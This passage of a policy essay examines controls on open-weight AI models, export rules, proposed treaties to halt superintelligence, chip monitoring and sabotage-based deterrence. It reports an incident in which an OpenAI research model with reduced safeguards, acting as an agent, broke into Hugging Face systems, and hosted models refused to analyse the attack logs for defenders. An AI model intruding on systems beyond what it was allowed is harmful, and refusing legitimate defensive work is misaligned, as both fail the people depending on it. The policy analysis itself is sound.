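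The letter had such a quick effect because one company ran every copy of both models. The same letter would have achieved little if Anthropic had already posted the weights.

| Form of the model | Who can stop its use | Position under US export rules |
|---|---|---|
| Weights kept secret | The developer, unless someone steals them | Giving them to a foreigner is probably an export |
| Hosted access | The developer, within minutes | Disputed since the June letter |
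| Published weights | Nobody can stop every user | Generally exempt, like other published software |

This leaves the government with the least power over the models whose safeguards are easiest to remove. A company could even see publishing its weights as a way to avoid another such order, although it would give up most of the income from selling access.

### Rules for open models in Washington

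The American government had already accepted that it could not control published weights when it issued an export rule in January 2025. The rule required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, but exempted open models. Perkins Coie, a law firm, explains that it also exempted any closed model trained with fewer calculations than it would take to match the best open model. Each release of a stronger open model would therefore have exempted more closed ones. This was sensible, since requiring a licence for a model weaker than one anyone can download protects little, but it meant that the least cautious developer would set the limit for everyone. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

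The administration then promoted open models. In August 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, contrasted its policy with the debate a year earlier about banning them, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025). An executive order of June 2026 set up voluntary cooperation between developers of leading models and the government before release. Testing before release matters more for an open model than for a hosted one because the developer cannot withdraw an open model if a problem appears later.

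Washington has since debated whether to ban Chinese models. *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) proposes managing their risks through mandatory safety tests, as for any other model. A ban could keep Chinese models out of government offices and large companies, which might be useful if the worry were hidden flaws or dependence on China. It would do much less to prevent crime, because a rule against the software would not deter someone planning to break into a hospital's computers, and people abroad would remain free to use it.

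Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, asks whether anyone could implement a wider ban on open weights. Governments could enforce one against domestic companies that train large models, because there are few of them and they have offices and bank accounts. Enforcing it against people who already have copies would be much harder. Such a ban would have much the same limits as New Jersey's law on gun files.

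### China's proposed controls

China could restrict the strongest open models at their source. On 16 October 2026 its government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft would prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for finding software flaws, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would also prohibit exports of the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data.

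The Chinese draft takes nearly the opposite approach to the American letter. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) explains that it covers the transfer of models containing restricted technology, but not access through websites and apps. Chinese companies could therefore keep selling foreigners access to their models, but would need permission to hand over some of the models themselves. Open-source exports would get simpler licences, and anything already public would be exempt. The controls would therefore apply just before a model is published, the last point at which they could work. The public consultation closed on 15 November.

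Observers disagree about how far Beijing will restrict downloads of Chinese AI models. *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier* (Fedasiuk, 2026) argues that the most powerful ones are unlikely to remain free to download. The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) argues that Beijing is only making clear that it could cut off access. President Xi Jinping called in July for both openness and controllability, and *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) concludes that the government has not decided how to balance them.

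China has reasons to keep publishing open models. The Jamestown Foundation describes its support for open weights as a hedge against American restrictions on computing exports. But an open model with exceptional hacking abilities would also be available to criminals and foreign governments that might attack China. China therefore has a reason to withhold such a model even if it doesn't trust the United States.

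The loss would affect many other countries. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, by Vivek Chilukuri, describes the October draft as a possible turn away from China's long support for open models and considers what it means for governments that want their own AI. An index he helped compile lists 50 government-backed projects to build language models outside the United States and China. According to *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, 40 of them disclose how they build their models, and 23 of those start at least partly from an existing open model. These governments could keep the copies they have, but their models would gradually fall behind if nobody published new open models.

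### Whether weights are speech

American efforts to license open weights would face the free-speech arguments that people made about encryption and printed guns. Weights are harder to defend as expression than source code, because no programmer can learn an idea by reading trillions of numbers. Under the test that Judge Krause applied to gun files, a developer would have to show that people use the weights to express something. The developer could argue that researchers publish weights so that others can study them, and that the model's purpose is to produce language.

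It is unclear whether this would persuade a court. Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any licensing system should include free-speech protections however judges rule. When American courts review licences for speech, they usually expect clear standards, a prompt decision and quick access to a judge. The June letter would have been a poor model for such a system because it was secret and took effect at once. These safeguards would slow officials down, but there is time for a hearing before a permanent act such as publishing weights. There might not be time for one before an order to stop an attack.

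### The case for restriction and the case for openness

Supporters of restriction mostly argue that release is permanent. A developer that misjudges a hosted model can repair or withdraw it, but a mistake with open weights lasts as long as anyone keeps a copy. Holding a model back also gives defenders time to fix software flaws before attackers get the same abilities without safeguards. These arguments are strongest when a model could help cause a disaster in one attempt, and weaker when its misuse would resemble ordinary online fraud.

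Supporters of open models cite lower prices, privacy, independent research and protection from a supplier that might change or withdraw its service. The June shutdown illustrates the last point, because customers lost Fable 5 overnight through no fault of their own. Nvidia's open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, makes a similar case but concedes that developers can't control weights once they are released. Microsoft (2026) published the same letter in August. Both companies would profit from wider use of open models, since Nvidia sells the processors that run them and Microsoft rents out computing power.

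In 2024, some members of Congress wanted new restrictions after Chinese researchers with military links adapted one of Meta's open models. CNAS's *The United States Must Win The Global Open Source AI Race* (2024) made a strategic argument against restrictions, that the world would then depend on Chinese open models instead. Chinese models have since taken the lead in open-weight use, though no such law was in place and American companies chose to keep their best models closed. Another article in Just Security adds that export controls on open models would do little about misuse inside the United States.

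An incident in July 2026 illustrates a more specific benefit of open models. Hugging Face, a company that distributes them, discovered that an AI agent had broken into some of its systems. Its staff wanted to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder, but the hosted models they tried refused because the records contained real attack commands. The staff finished the work with GLM-5.2, an open model that they ran on their own machines. OpenAI later found that one of its unreleased research models, which it had been testing with reduced safeguards, was mainly responsible for the break-in.

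In this case keeping the weights secret did not prevent an attack, and safeguards on other closed models hindered the defence. But the incident doesn't show that everyone needs access to such weights. Commey suggests that hospitals, power companies and similar organisations could keep an approved model on their own machines, or that providers could offer emergency access to people whose identity they have checked.

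### Whom withholding delays

Commey's paper models this dispute mathematically. A developer already has a powerful AI system that is useful for both attack and defence. If the developer withholds it, other people may still obtain a substitute through theft, distillation, their own research or another company's release. The paper's question is which people get a substitute first.

The model gives each group a constant rate, λ, at which its members obtain a substitute. The average wait is 1/λ years, and the chance of having a substitute by time *t* is

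1 − e^(−λ*t*)

where e is about 2.718. Immediate release raises that chance to 100%, so the increase it causes is e^(−λ*t*). In the paper's main example, λ is 0.95 for sophisticated attackers, such as a foreign intelligence agency, and 0.70 for defenders, such as the volunteers who maintain free software. Their average waits are about 13 and 17 months. The model also includes opportunistic attackers, who would hardly ever find a substitute by themselves.

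| Group | Chance of having a substitute after one year | Increase from immediate release |
|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 61% | 39 percentage points |
| Defenders | 50% | 50 percentage points |
| Opportunistic attackers | Close to 0% | Nearly 100 percentage points |

Withholding the model thus delays defenders more than it delays a foreign intelligence agency. This is the paper's central result, and it holds whenever sophisticated attackers find substitutes faster than defenders do and the model is equally useful to both. It does not show that release is better, because withholding delays opportunistic attackers most of all. Withholding can also delay sophisticated attackers more than it delays defenders. If λ were 0.2 for sophisticated attackers and 1.5 for defenders, release would add 82 points for the attackers and 22 for the defenders.

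Commey then compares four policies: keeping the model hosted, giving it to selected defenders before releasing it to everyone, releasing the weights with safeguards, and releasing them with almost none. Commey assumes that sophisticated attackers can remove the safeguards but that some casual ones will not bother, and adds up the benefits and harms of each policy over time, including a penalty for releases that nobody can undo.

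In the main example, the best policy gives defenders a head start of 1.72 years. Immediate release with safeguards ranks a close second, and keeping the model hosted ranks third. Commey warns against treating 1.72 years as a recommendation, because the calculation capped the head start at two years.

A head start helps only if defenders use it to put protection in place. Suppose they need five months on average to do this, and attackers need 13 months to find a substitute. By the paper's formula, a one-year head start then gives defenders about a 70% chance of finishing first. If defenders need two years and attackers three months, the chance falls to 11%, and even an unlimited head start would hardly raise it.

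Commey also tried 2,048 combinations of values. Release with safeguards came out best in 43.6% of them, a head start for defenders in 31.3%, hosting in 18.3% and release with few safeguards in 6.8%. These figures depend on which values the researcher allows, so they are not probabilities. With a wider range, hosting was best in 32.3% of cases, almost as often as release with safeguards. Faster substitution by attackers made hosting less attractive, and more opportunistic misuse made it much more attractive.

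Nobody has measured most of the quantities, as the paper acknowledges. It also assumes that each group obtains a substitute independently. This is doubtful because the most likely substitute is a Chinese open model, which attackers and defenders could download on the same day. Such a release would narrow the gap between the groups, though one might put the model to use sooner. Users of the paper's model also have to supply a number for the harm a catastrophe would do. Someone who thinks that one opportunistic attacker could start a pandemic will enter a very large number, and hosting will then be the better option almost regardless of how quickly spies find substitutes.

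The paper is most useful for identifying what each side needs to show. A company that says it is buying time by withholding a model should be able to say whom it is delaying and what defenders are doing meanwhile. A company that releases a model to help defenders should have some evidence that they can run it and will act on what it finds.

### Controls after release

In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) accepts that developers lose control once they publish weights, but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Computing power is the obvious one, since a large model needs many specialised chips. Chip controls can slow the training of new models, but they cannot remove existing models from the machines that already run them. According to an article in Just Security, export controls are likely to delay the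 spread of openly released technology but not contain it.

Cloud companies could control the use of the largest models more directly. Most people who wanted to run Kimi K3 would have to rent the hardware, and the cloud company could check who they are, look for signs of attacks and close their accounts. This resembles the screening of DNA orders and has the same weakness, because customers can move to a less careful supplier. Cloud companies would also have to inspect what their customers are doing, which many businesses would resist because they chose an open model to keep their data private. The control does not work on small models, and it will cover fewer dangerous models if developers keep fitting more ability into less hardware.

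Other controls apply to what people do rather than the software they use. Breaking into a computer is a crime in most countries whether or not the intruder used AI, and a company that makes DNA can refuse an order whether or not AI helped to write it. Such controls don't restrict honest users or require anyone to find every copy of the weights. They work poorly against attackers whom the police cannot identify or whose government protects them.

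Developers can also release a model in stages. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends responsible openness, and spending on technical safeguards and on preparing society, rather than a choice between full release and none. OpenAI staged its release of GPT-2 in 2019, publishing the largest version about nine months after announcing the model. Moonshot waited only eleven days with Kimi K3, which is hardly long enough for most organisations to test and install a fix.

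Defenders could use such a delay better if they learned about flaws sooner. In July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearing house that collects reports of software flaws found with AI, checks them and passes them to the government and companies that run critical infrastructure. In the announcement, the White House said Gold Eagle had begun receiving and ranking reports, but gave no figures on how long repairs took.

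## Proposed agreements to halt AI development when the methods are published

No government can withdraw model weights once a developer has published them, so some people want to stop anyone from training a more dangerous model. But much of the knowledge needed for training is public too. In 2017 Google researchers published the design of the transformer, which nearly all leading language models use, and the Chinese company DeepSeek has described in detail how it trained some of its models.

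The most ambitious proposals aim to prevent superintelligence, AI much more capable than people at every kind of intellectual work. Their supporters fear that nobody could control such a system and that it might cause human extinction. Experts disagree about how likely this is. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, in which 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at everything.

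### Chips as the counterpart of fissile material

Most of these proposals would control advanced chips as nuclear agreements control enriched uranium and plutonium. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips designed for AI, and few companies can make them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) reports that each type of dual-use equipment on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the chips. The other main suppliers are in the United States, Japan and South Korea, so a handful of friendly governments could together control the supply of chips.

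The largest data centres are also much easier to find than a centrifuge plant, because they use so much power. Belfield thought that by 2030 a single training run could draw 5 gigawatts, as much as a city of a million people. Critics of the nuclear comparison object that AI is software, which inspectors can't weigh or count. Belfield replies that this is true of a finished model, but that training needs expensive machines and a great deal of electricity. A rule on the most advanced AI chips could leave ordinary computing alone, because only about one in 400,000 chips is of that kind.

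The United States already uses this chokepoint against China. Since October 2022 it has required licences to export the best AI chips and the equipment for making them, and the Netherlands and Japan have restricted exports of their own chipmaking equipment. Belfield considered smuggling fairly minor. CNAS later estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, a range too wide to judge confidently how well the controls work.

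Washington also adjusts the controls to suit its trade policy. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell one of its better chips to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a quarter of the revenue. His administration tightened the restrictions again just before he met President Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

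Chips are harder to control than fissile material in several respects. Highly enriched uranium has few civilian uses, so an undeclared stock of it is strong evidence of a weapons programme. But companies have bought millions of AI chips for ordinary business, so an inspector who finds 10,000 of them may have found only a chatbot service. Training does not use up chips, so they are more like centrifuges than uranium. Unlike enriched uranium, the model they produce is a file that people can copy.

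Belfield sees an advantage in how quickly chips become outdated, because a country that can't buy new ones soon falls behind. This matters in a race to have the best model, but it is less reassuring if AI becomes dangerous at a fixed level of ability, because old chips keep working and better methods let them do more.

### How a fixed limit loses force

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. Suppose an agreement limits how much computing anyone may use to train a model, and a dangerous system would need 64 times the limit today. If the computing needed halves each year, the system could be trained within the limit after six years.

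| Years after the agreement | Computing needed, if it halves each year | Computing needed, if it falls to a third each year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64 times the limit | 64 times the limit |
| 2 | 16 times | 7 times |
| 4 | 4 times | 0.8 times |
| 6 | Equal to the limit | 0.1 times |

If the compute needed to train the dangerous system halves every year, somebody could lawfully train it after six years. Making the limit ten times lower would delay this by only about 3.3 years, because a tenfold reduction equals about 3.3 halvings.

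The last column uses a rate that Scher and colleagues take from a 2024 study, and that rate may now be too low. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the evaluator METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because the company was using AI in its research. METR measured the models' abilities, not the computing needed to train them, so its figure can't directly replace the older one.

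Governments could keep lowering the limit, but they would eventually have to monitor ordinary computers. The agreement Scher and colleagues propose would let people keep up to 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored buildings. If the computing needed fell by two-thirds each year, an equally protective limit would be less than one chip after three years. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try, so they want to restrict research as well. If research slowed until the computing needed halved only once a decade, the six years in the example would become sixty.

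### What the proposals would ban

The four proposals below differ greatly in how much they would stop. Belfield wants to regulate advanced AI rather than halt it. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted a treaty for a halt that might last decades. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) compares several plans and adds some new ones, including a moratorium on making chips. The fourth is an American bill, which Sanders and Casar summarise for the public in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

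| Proposal | What it would ban | What officials would monitor | How they would enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield's agency and chip agreement | Exports of the best chips to countries that do not meet the agency's standards | Chip sales, data centres and large training runs | Loss of access to new chips |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Training above 10^24 calculations, and research towards superintelligence | Chips, data centres and researchers | Export controls and sanctions, then disruption of the project |
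| Chip production moratorium | Manufacture of new advanced AI chips | Chip factories | Action by one country as a last resort |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence, and for a time all advanced AI development | AI systems throughout their development and use | Up to 20 years in prison, and a "corporate death penalty" |

Belfield modelled his International AI Agency on the IAEA. It would set safety standards, check that countries met them and help members benefit from AI. His Secure Chips Agreement would be the counterpart of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and would deny the best chips to countries that failed the checks. It could begin with a registry of chip sales, which would need reports from only six companies. He expects inspections to take much longer to set up, since the IAEA's model agreement on them came about thirteen years after its founding.

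Belfield thinks the agency would probably begin without China, because of the rivalry with the United States and fears of espionage. An agreement among American allies could prevent careless development in countries that import all their chips, but it could not halt AI worldwide while China had its own companies, chips and researchers. He also accepts that excluded countries might resent the arrangement, as many non-nuclear states resent the privileges of the five recognised nuclear powers.

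The MIRI draft instead depends on the United States and China leading together. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries would last perhaps two years before somebody else did. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 calculations would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. The upper limit would have ruled out DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, which used about four times as much computing. People could keep using existing AI, and developers could still build specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

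Inspectors would have to find the chips and check whether a data centre was training new models or only running existing ones. MIRI wants inspectors to have continuous access until engineers develop tamper-resistant monitoring inside the chips. Critics worry that a government could use such a system to control its people. Scher and colleagues answer that without an agreement, between one and ten people might control superintelligence, which would be a greater threat to freedom. That reply is convincing only to people who expect superintelligence soon, because anyone who doubts it would see new surveillance with little benefit.

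Barnett and colleagues' moratorium needs less information. Inspectors would only have to know that factories had stopped making new chips, not how anyone was using existing ones. Advanced chip factories are few, large and fragile, and rivals could check from satellite images and electricity use that a factory had closed. But the moratorium would leave every existing chip in use. When they proposed it in 2025, Barnett and colleagues expected the world's AI computing power to grow tenfold within two years, so the moratorium would protect less the later it started.

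They also rated 35 measures for readiness. They judged 15 highly ready, including tracking chip shipments and inspecting data centres, and said 12 needed significant work. The other eight, including most of the ways to monitor computing from inside the chip, had no working prototypes. Governments could therefore already count and inspect chips, but could not yet check remotely what the chips were doing.

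### What to do about research that is already public

A treaty that restricts AI research needs a way to check that people are complying. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, considers 28 ways to do this and finds that research leaves much less physical evidence than training. He cites a finding that about half the innovations behind two leading models required fewer than eight H100 chips to develop. He knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small. However, ideas that work in small experiments often fail in large ones, so researchers usually need larger experiments to learn whether an idea is useful, and these are easier to notice.

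Scher would leave published research public, and inspectors would treat known methods as a baseline. Anyone training a model in a monitored data centre would submit the code, and reviewers, probably using software, would check that every method in it was either already known or irrelevant to advanced AI. A company could use the transformer, for example, but not a new and better design. An unfamiliar method would suggest that somebody had continued forbidden research. Publication would help inspectors identify which methods are old, and the limit on computing would restrict what people could do with those methods.

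For research that is not yet public, he suggests that scientists in sensitive fields submit results for review before publication. His precedents are American patent secrecy orders and the "born secret" rule, which the government invoked when it sued to stop *The Progressive* from publishing an article. But the lawsuit drew attention to the article.

Companies would also have to protect the methods they have kept secret. Scher thinks open research may be only several months behind the companies, and many of the secrets are small ideas that an employee could remember. He expects secrecy to delay forbidden projects at first but to give no lasting assurance.

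Some of Scher's other measures rely on interviews and whistleblowers. Perhaps tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the most capable AI, few enough for officials to interview many of them. Whistleblowers could receive rewards, as they do from America's securities regulator, which has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher also borrows the challenge inspection from the Chemical Weapons Convention, although no government has ever requested one under that treaty.

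He guesses that outlawing the research would cut research effort to 1–10% of its previous level, because most companies, investors and scientists obey the law. The figure is speculative, but it addresses the objection that bans restrain only those willing to comply. If progress normally requires thousands of people and billions of dollars, losing everyone who complies would slow it greatly, even if some people carried on in secret.

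This advantage weakens as AI does more of the research. A forbidden project would then need computing power but few human experts, so fewer people would be in a position to report it. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem, especially if AI systems that are capable researchers exist before an agreement begins. The MIRI draft also assumes that governments act before such systems exist, because they would otherwise have to control the running of existing models as well as the training of new ones. METR's estimate suggests that the time to act early is running out and may already have passed.

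### The American bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it later that month. The bill would pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had written safety rules, and it would permanently ban superintelligence. The agency would supervise the removal of dangerous abilities from AI systems and the destruction of any superintelligence. The bill's prison terms resemble existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders.

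The sponsors define superintelligence broadly, as any system that matches human performance across a wide range of tasks or could easily be modified to do so. The bill also prohibits systems with any one of six "precursor" traits, the first being the ability "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects that this would outlaw models already in use, since the sponsors themselves say that today's models can automate such research. Supporters might welcome that result, but companies would struggle to know in advance which of their products were illegal. A limit on computing is a cruder measure of danger, but developers can calculate whether they comply.

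Other critics disagree about how much restraint is needed. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, called banning advances in AI "a profound mistake" because it would sacrifice medical and economic benefits (ITIF, 2026). In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) supports a new agency and could accept a pause, even one lasting years, but opposes a permanent ban by one country.

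The bill would make it American policy to seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence elsewhere, but the domestic ban would take effect whether or not other countries agreed. MIRI estimates that American companies would then lose their lead in about six months. An earlier bill, which Sanders proposed in March 2026, would put more direct pressure on other governments by restricting exports of AI hardware to countries without safety laws comparable to America's. It would also stop construction of large data centres until Congress passed such laws, according to a summary by congress.wiki (2026).

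Congress has passed neither bill, and both will lapse in January 2027 unless it acts first. Casar has said a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs better AI, should be a priority for the next Congress and might attract Republican support.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025) expect governments to stop one another even without a treaty. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the AI company Scale AI at the time. In *Superintelligence Strategy* they argue that any major power would sabotage a rival's project before it got close to superintelligence, because a rival that succeeded might dominate everyone else or lose control of the system. Knowing this, each government would hold back. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual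 assured destruction, and think it already describes relations between the leading AI powers.

The sabotage could begin with spying and covert interference and escalate to open cyberattacks or, as a last resort, air strikes on data centres. Hendrycks and his co-authors combine this threat against rival powers with export controls on chips and better protection of model weights and research secrets, to keep AI from terrorists and hostile governments that deterrence might not restrain.

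Critics doubt that governments could detect a dangerous project in time. Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, argued in 2025 that progress towards superintelligence, unlike a missile launch, is hard to see. Satellite photographs of a data centre don't show how capable its models are, and nobody has agreed how much progress would justify an attack. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied that deterrence doesn't require perfect information. AI companies employ many people and are hard to secure against spies, and a government unsure how much progress would provoke its rival to attack might stop well short of that point. Their reply is more persuasive for a large company than for a secret state programme. Uncertainty could also lead a frightened government to attack a harmless project.

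Sabotage also risks escalation. In a 2025 commentary, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND criticised the comparison with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas a government using sabotage would have to strike first, based on what it thought its rival was about to achieve. If the rival had nuclear weapons, bombing its data centres could start a much larger war. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that governments explain in advance how they would respond, use milder measures first and build data centres far from cities. These precautions would reduce accidental deaths and misunderstandings, but they would not help much if the target regarded any attack on its territory as an act of war.

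A government could also make its project harder to disrupt by spreading its computing over many sites, protecting some of them underground and keeping copies of its models elsewhere. Hendrycks and his colleagues answer that large protected sites take years to build, so rivals would have time to notice and interfere, and that disrupting a complicated project is much easier than completing one. This is plausible while progress depends on enormous training runs, but less so as the computing needed falls. Destroying a data centre also accomplishes little once copies of a dangerous model exist, and researchers would keep their knowledge, as nuclear scientists in Iraq and Iran did after the bombing of nuclear sites there.

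The MIRI treaty would also allow members to disrupt a forbidden project if sanctions failed, so it does not avoid these dangers. But it would give governments agreed limits and inspections to rely on before deciding to attack. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends inspections too, with AI systems doing some of the checking so that companies don't have to reveal all their secrets to foreigners. A government might accept inspections if the alternative were repeated sabotage.

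### What the United States and China have agreed

No agreement between the United States and China limits the training of advanced AI. After a three-day summit in Washington in September 2026, the two countries announced regular talks on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, Associated Press, 2026). The White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and China called them an AI dialogue. The American name can mislead because the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The next exchange was due by November.

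Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance reported that they agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety and discussed superintelligence without defining it. But at the same gathering, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

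The next day US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A narrower statement by Xi and President Biden in 2024 said that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither government has explained how the new understanding will work.

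A channel for communicating about incidents can still be useful. The superpowers' Cold War telephone and telegraph links gave leaders a way to prevent misunderstandings, even though they did not remove any weapons. MIRI's treaty plan also begins with confidence-building measures and would add limits later.

Chips are a harder subject for the two governments. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that they left their disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved in Shenzhen. The United States uses those controls to stay ahead of China. To carry out a halt, it would have to use its control over the chip supply to hold back its own companies too, and China would have to believe that it was doing so.

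## What the cases have in common and where they differ

In all eight cases, someone has pursued the technology after the knowledge became public, but its spread has ranged from nine nuclear powers to millions of armed drones.

| Case | What is public | What remains scarce | Who has gone ahead | Control tried | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear bomb designs | Basic designs, in varying detail | Highly enriched uranium and plutonium | Nine governments that now have the bomb | Secrecy; inspection of nuclear material | Fewer nuclear powers than the 15 or 20 Kennedy feared |
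| Uranium centrifuges | How simple machines work; Khan sold fuller drawings privately | Good engineers and managers; some precise parts | Pakistan, Iran, North Korea and, briefly, Libya | Export controls, sanctions, sabotage, air strikes | Libya gave up; Pakistan and North Korea have bombs; Iran's stock is unverified |
| Chemical weapons | Chemistry of the older agents | Skill and plant for large-scale production | Syria under Assad, Aum Shinrikyo, assassins | Ban with inspections | Members destroyed all declared stockpiles; some hid weapons and used them |
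| Pathogens | Genomes and many laboratory methods | Laboratory skill; DNA from suppliers that screen orders | The Soviet Union; the sender of the anthrax letters | Ban without inspectors; DNA screening | A huge secret Soviet programme; few deaths from private attacks |
| Printed guns | Complete files | Ammunition | Hobbyists, criminals, rebels in Myanmar | Takedown orders, licences, bans on making guns | Files are permanent; known attacks are rare |
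| Armed drones | Autopilot and recognition software | Explosives, jam-resistant radios | Russia, Ukraine, many other armies and armed groups | Export rules; talks on autonomous weapons | Mass production and no binding limit on autonomy |
| Open-weight AI models | The finished model | Computing power for the largest models | Mostly Chinese developers, and their users worldwide | Export rules, mostly exempting published weights | Open models were four to seven months behind in hacking ability |
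| Advanced AI research | The transformer and many training methods | Advanced chips, unpublished methods | AI companies, chiefly American and Chinese | Chip export controls; a halt is only proposed | Rapid progress and no agreed limit |

Eight cases are too few to show which differences matter, especially since several differences occur together. Studies that compare many weapons can help, but most concern agreements between governments, so they are of little use for understanding people who print guns at home.

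### Forty-four attempts at arms control

Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth's survey for CNAS lists 44 attempts to limit weapons, from ancient Hindu rules against poisoned arrows to recent nuclear treaties. The list comes from Scharre's doctoral thesis and is not a random sample. Scharre and Lamberth call an attempt successful if it restrained what governments did, even if some broke the rules.

The verdicts on the 44 attempts are that 29 succeeded at least partly, six failed, three were short-lived and three others eventually collapsed. The outcomes of the remaining three are unknown. About seven in ten of the attempts with a known outcome had some lasting success.

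That rate overstates how controllable weapons are. The list leaves out every weapon that nobody tried to limit, and Scharre and Lamberth regard arms control as the exception. Some entries overlap, since four of them deal with poison gas. Others ban weapons from places where governments had little wish to put them, such as the Moon. Scharre and Lamberth also sometimes judge success generously. They rate the Biological Weapons Convention as generally successful "with some exceptions", although one exception was the huge Soviet programme.

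The conditions Scharre and Lamberth link with success are more useful than the total. Governments have to want the limit, which depends mainly on how valuable the weapon is in war and how horrible or destabilising it seems. Scharre and Lamberth build on work by the legal scholars Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof, who also consider a weapon's effectiveness the most important factor. The limit must then be workable. It needs a clear line, rules that soldiers can follow in battle, and some way to see whether others comply. It also helps if only a few countries' consent is essential.

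Complete bans have lasted better than rules that permit a weapon in some circumstances. Before the Second World War, governments agreed on limits to submarine attacks and to the bombing of cities, and both collapsed in wartime. The ban on blinding lasers is also limited, but it has held. It forbids a recognisable type of weapon, whereas the submarine rules relied on captains to use a legal weapon with restraint. The proposed rules for autonomous weapons contain both kinds of limit. This evidence suggests that the restrictions on where and how long a legal weapon may operate would fail first in a war.

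Whether an agreement is legally binding seems to make little difference. Scharre and Lamberth put more weight on the fear of retaliation in kind. Germany used poison gas extensively in the Second World War, but never against countries that could have used it in return. Fear of retaliation cannot restrain a government that attacks its own defenceless citizens, as Assad did, or an individual whom nobody can identify.

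Japan's restriction of firearms is the closest historical precedent for control after a design has spread. Tens of thousands of Japanese soldiers carried guns in the invasion of Korea in 1592, so knowledge of firearms was common. From 1607 the new Tokugawa government moved the gunsmiths to one city, required its approval for every order and paid them whether or not they made anything. Production eventually fell to a few dozen large guns one year and 250 to 300 small ones the next. At that rate, a century's output of small guns would have armed about 3% of Japan's half a million samurai.

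The Tokugawa government limited arms by controlling the skilled labour needed to make them, and the policy lasted about 250 years. But when an American fleet arrived in 1853 to make Japan open its ports, the country had only small coastal cannons, more than two centuries old, to oppose it. One government could restrain everyone under its rule, but its policy could not last once a well-armed foreign power arrived.

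### Weapons that look like civilian goods

Almost every technology in the table has peaceful uses, but dual use has prevented agreements on some more often than on others. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), which *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) applies to AI, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe examined why by measuring two attributes, distinguishability and integration. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military use from civilian use. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology.

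Vaynman and Volpe compiled 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or weapon platforms in the modern era, and checked the list against the texts of arms control agreements from 1816 to 2010. They rated each technology high or low on both attributes and studied the attempts to limit it. Because some technologies changed over time, the 24 technologies produced 29 cases.

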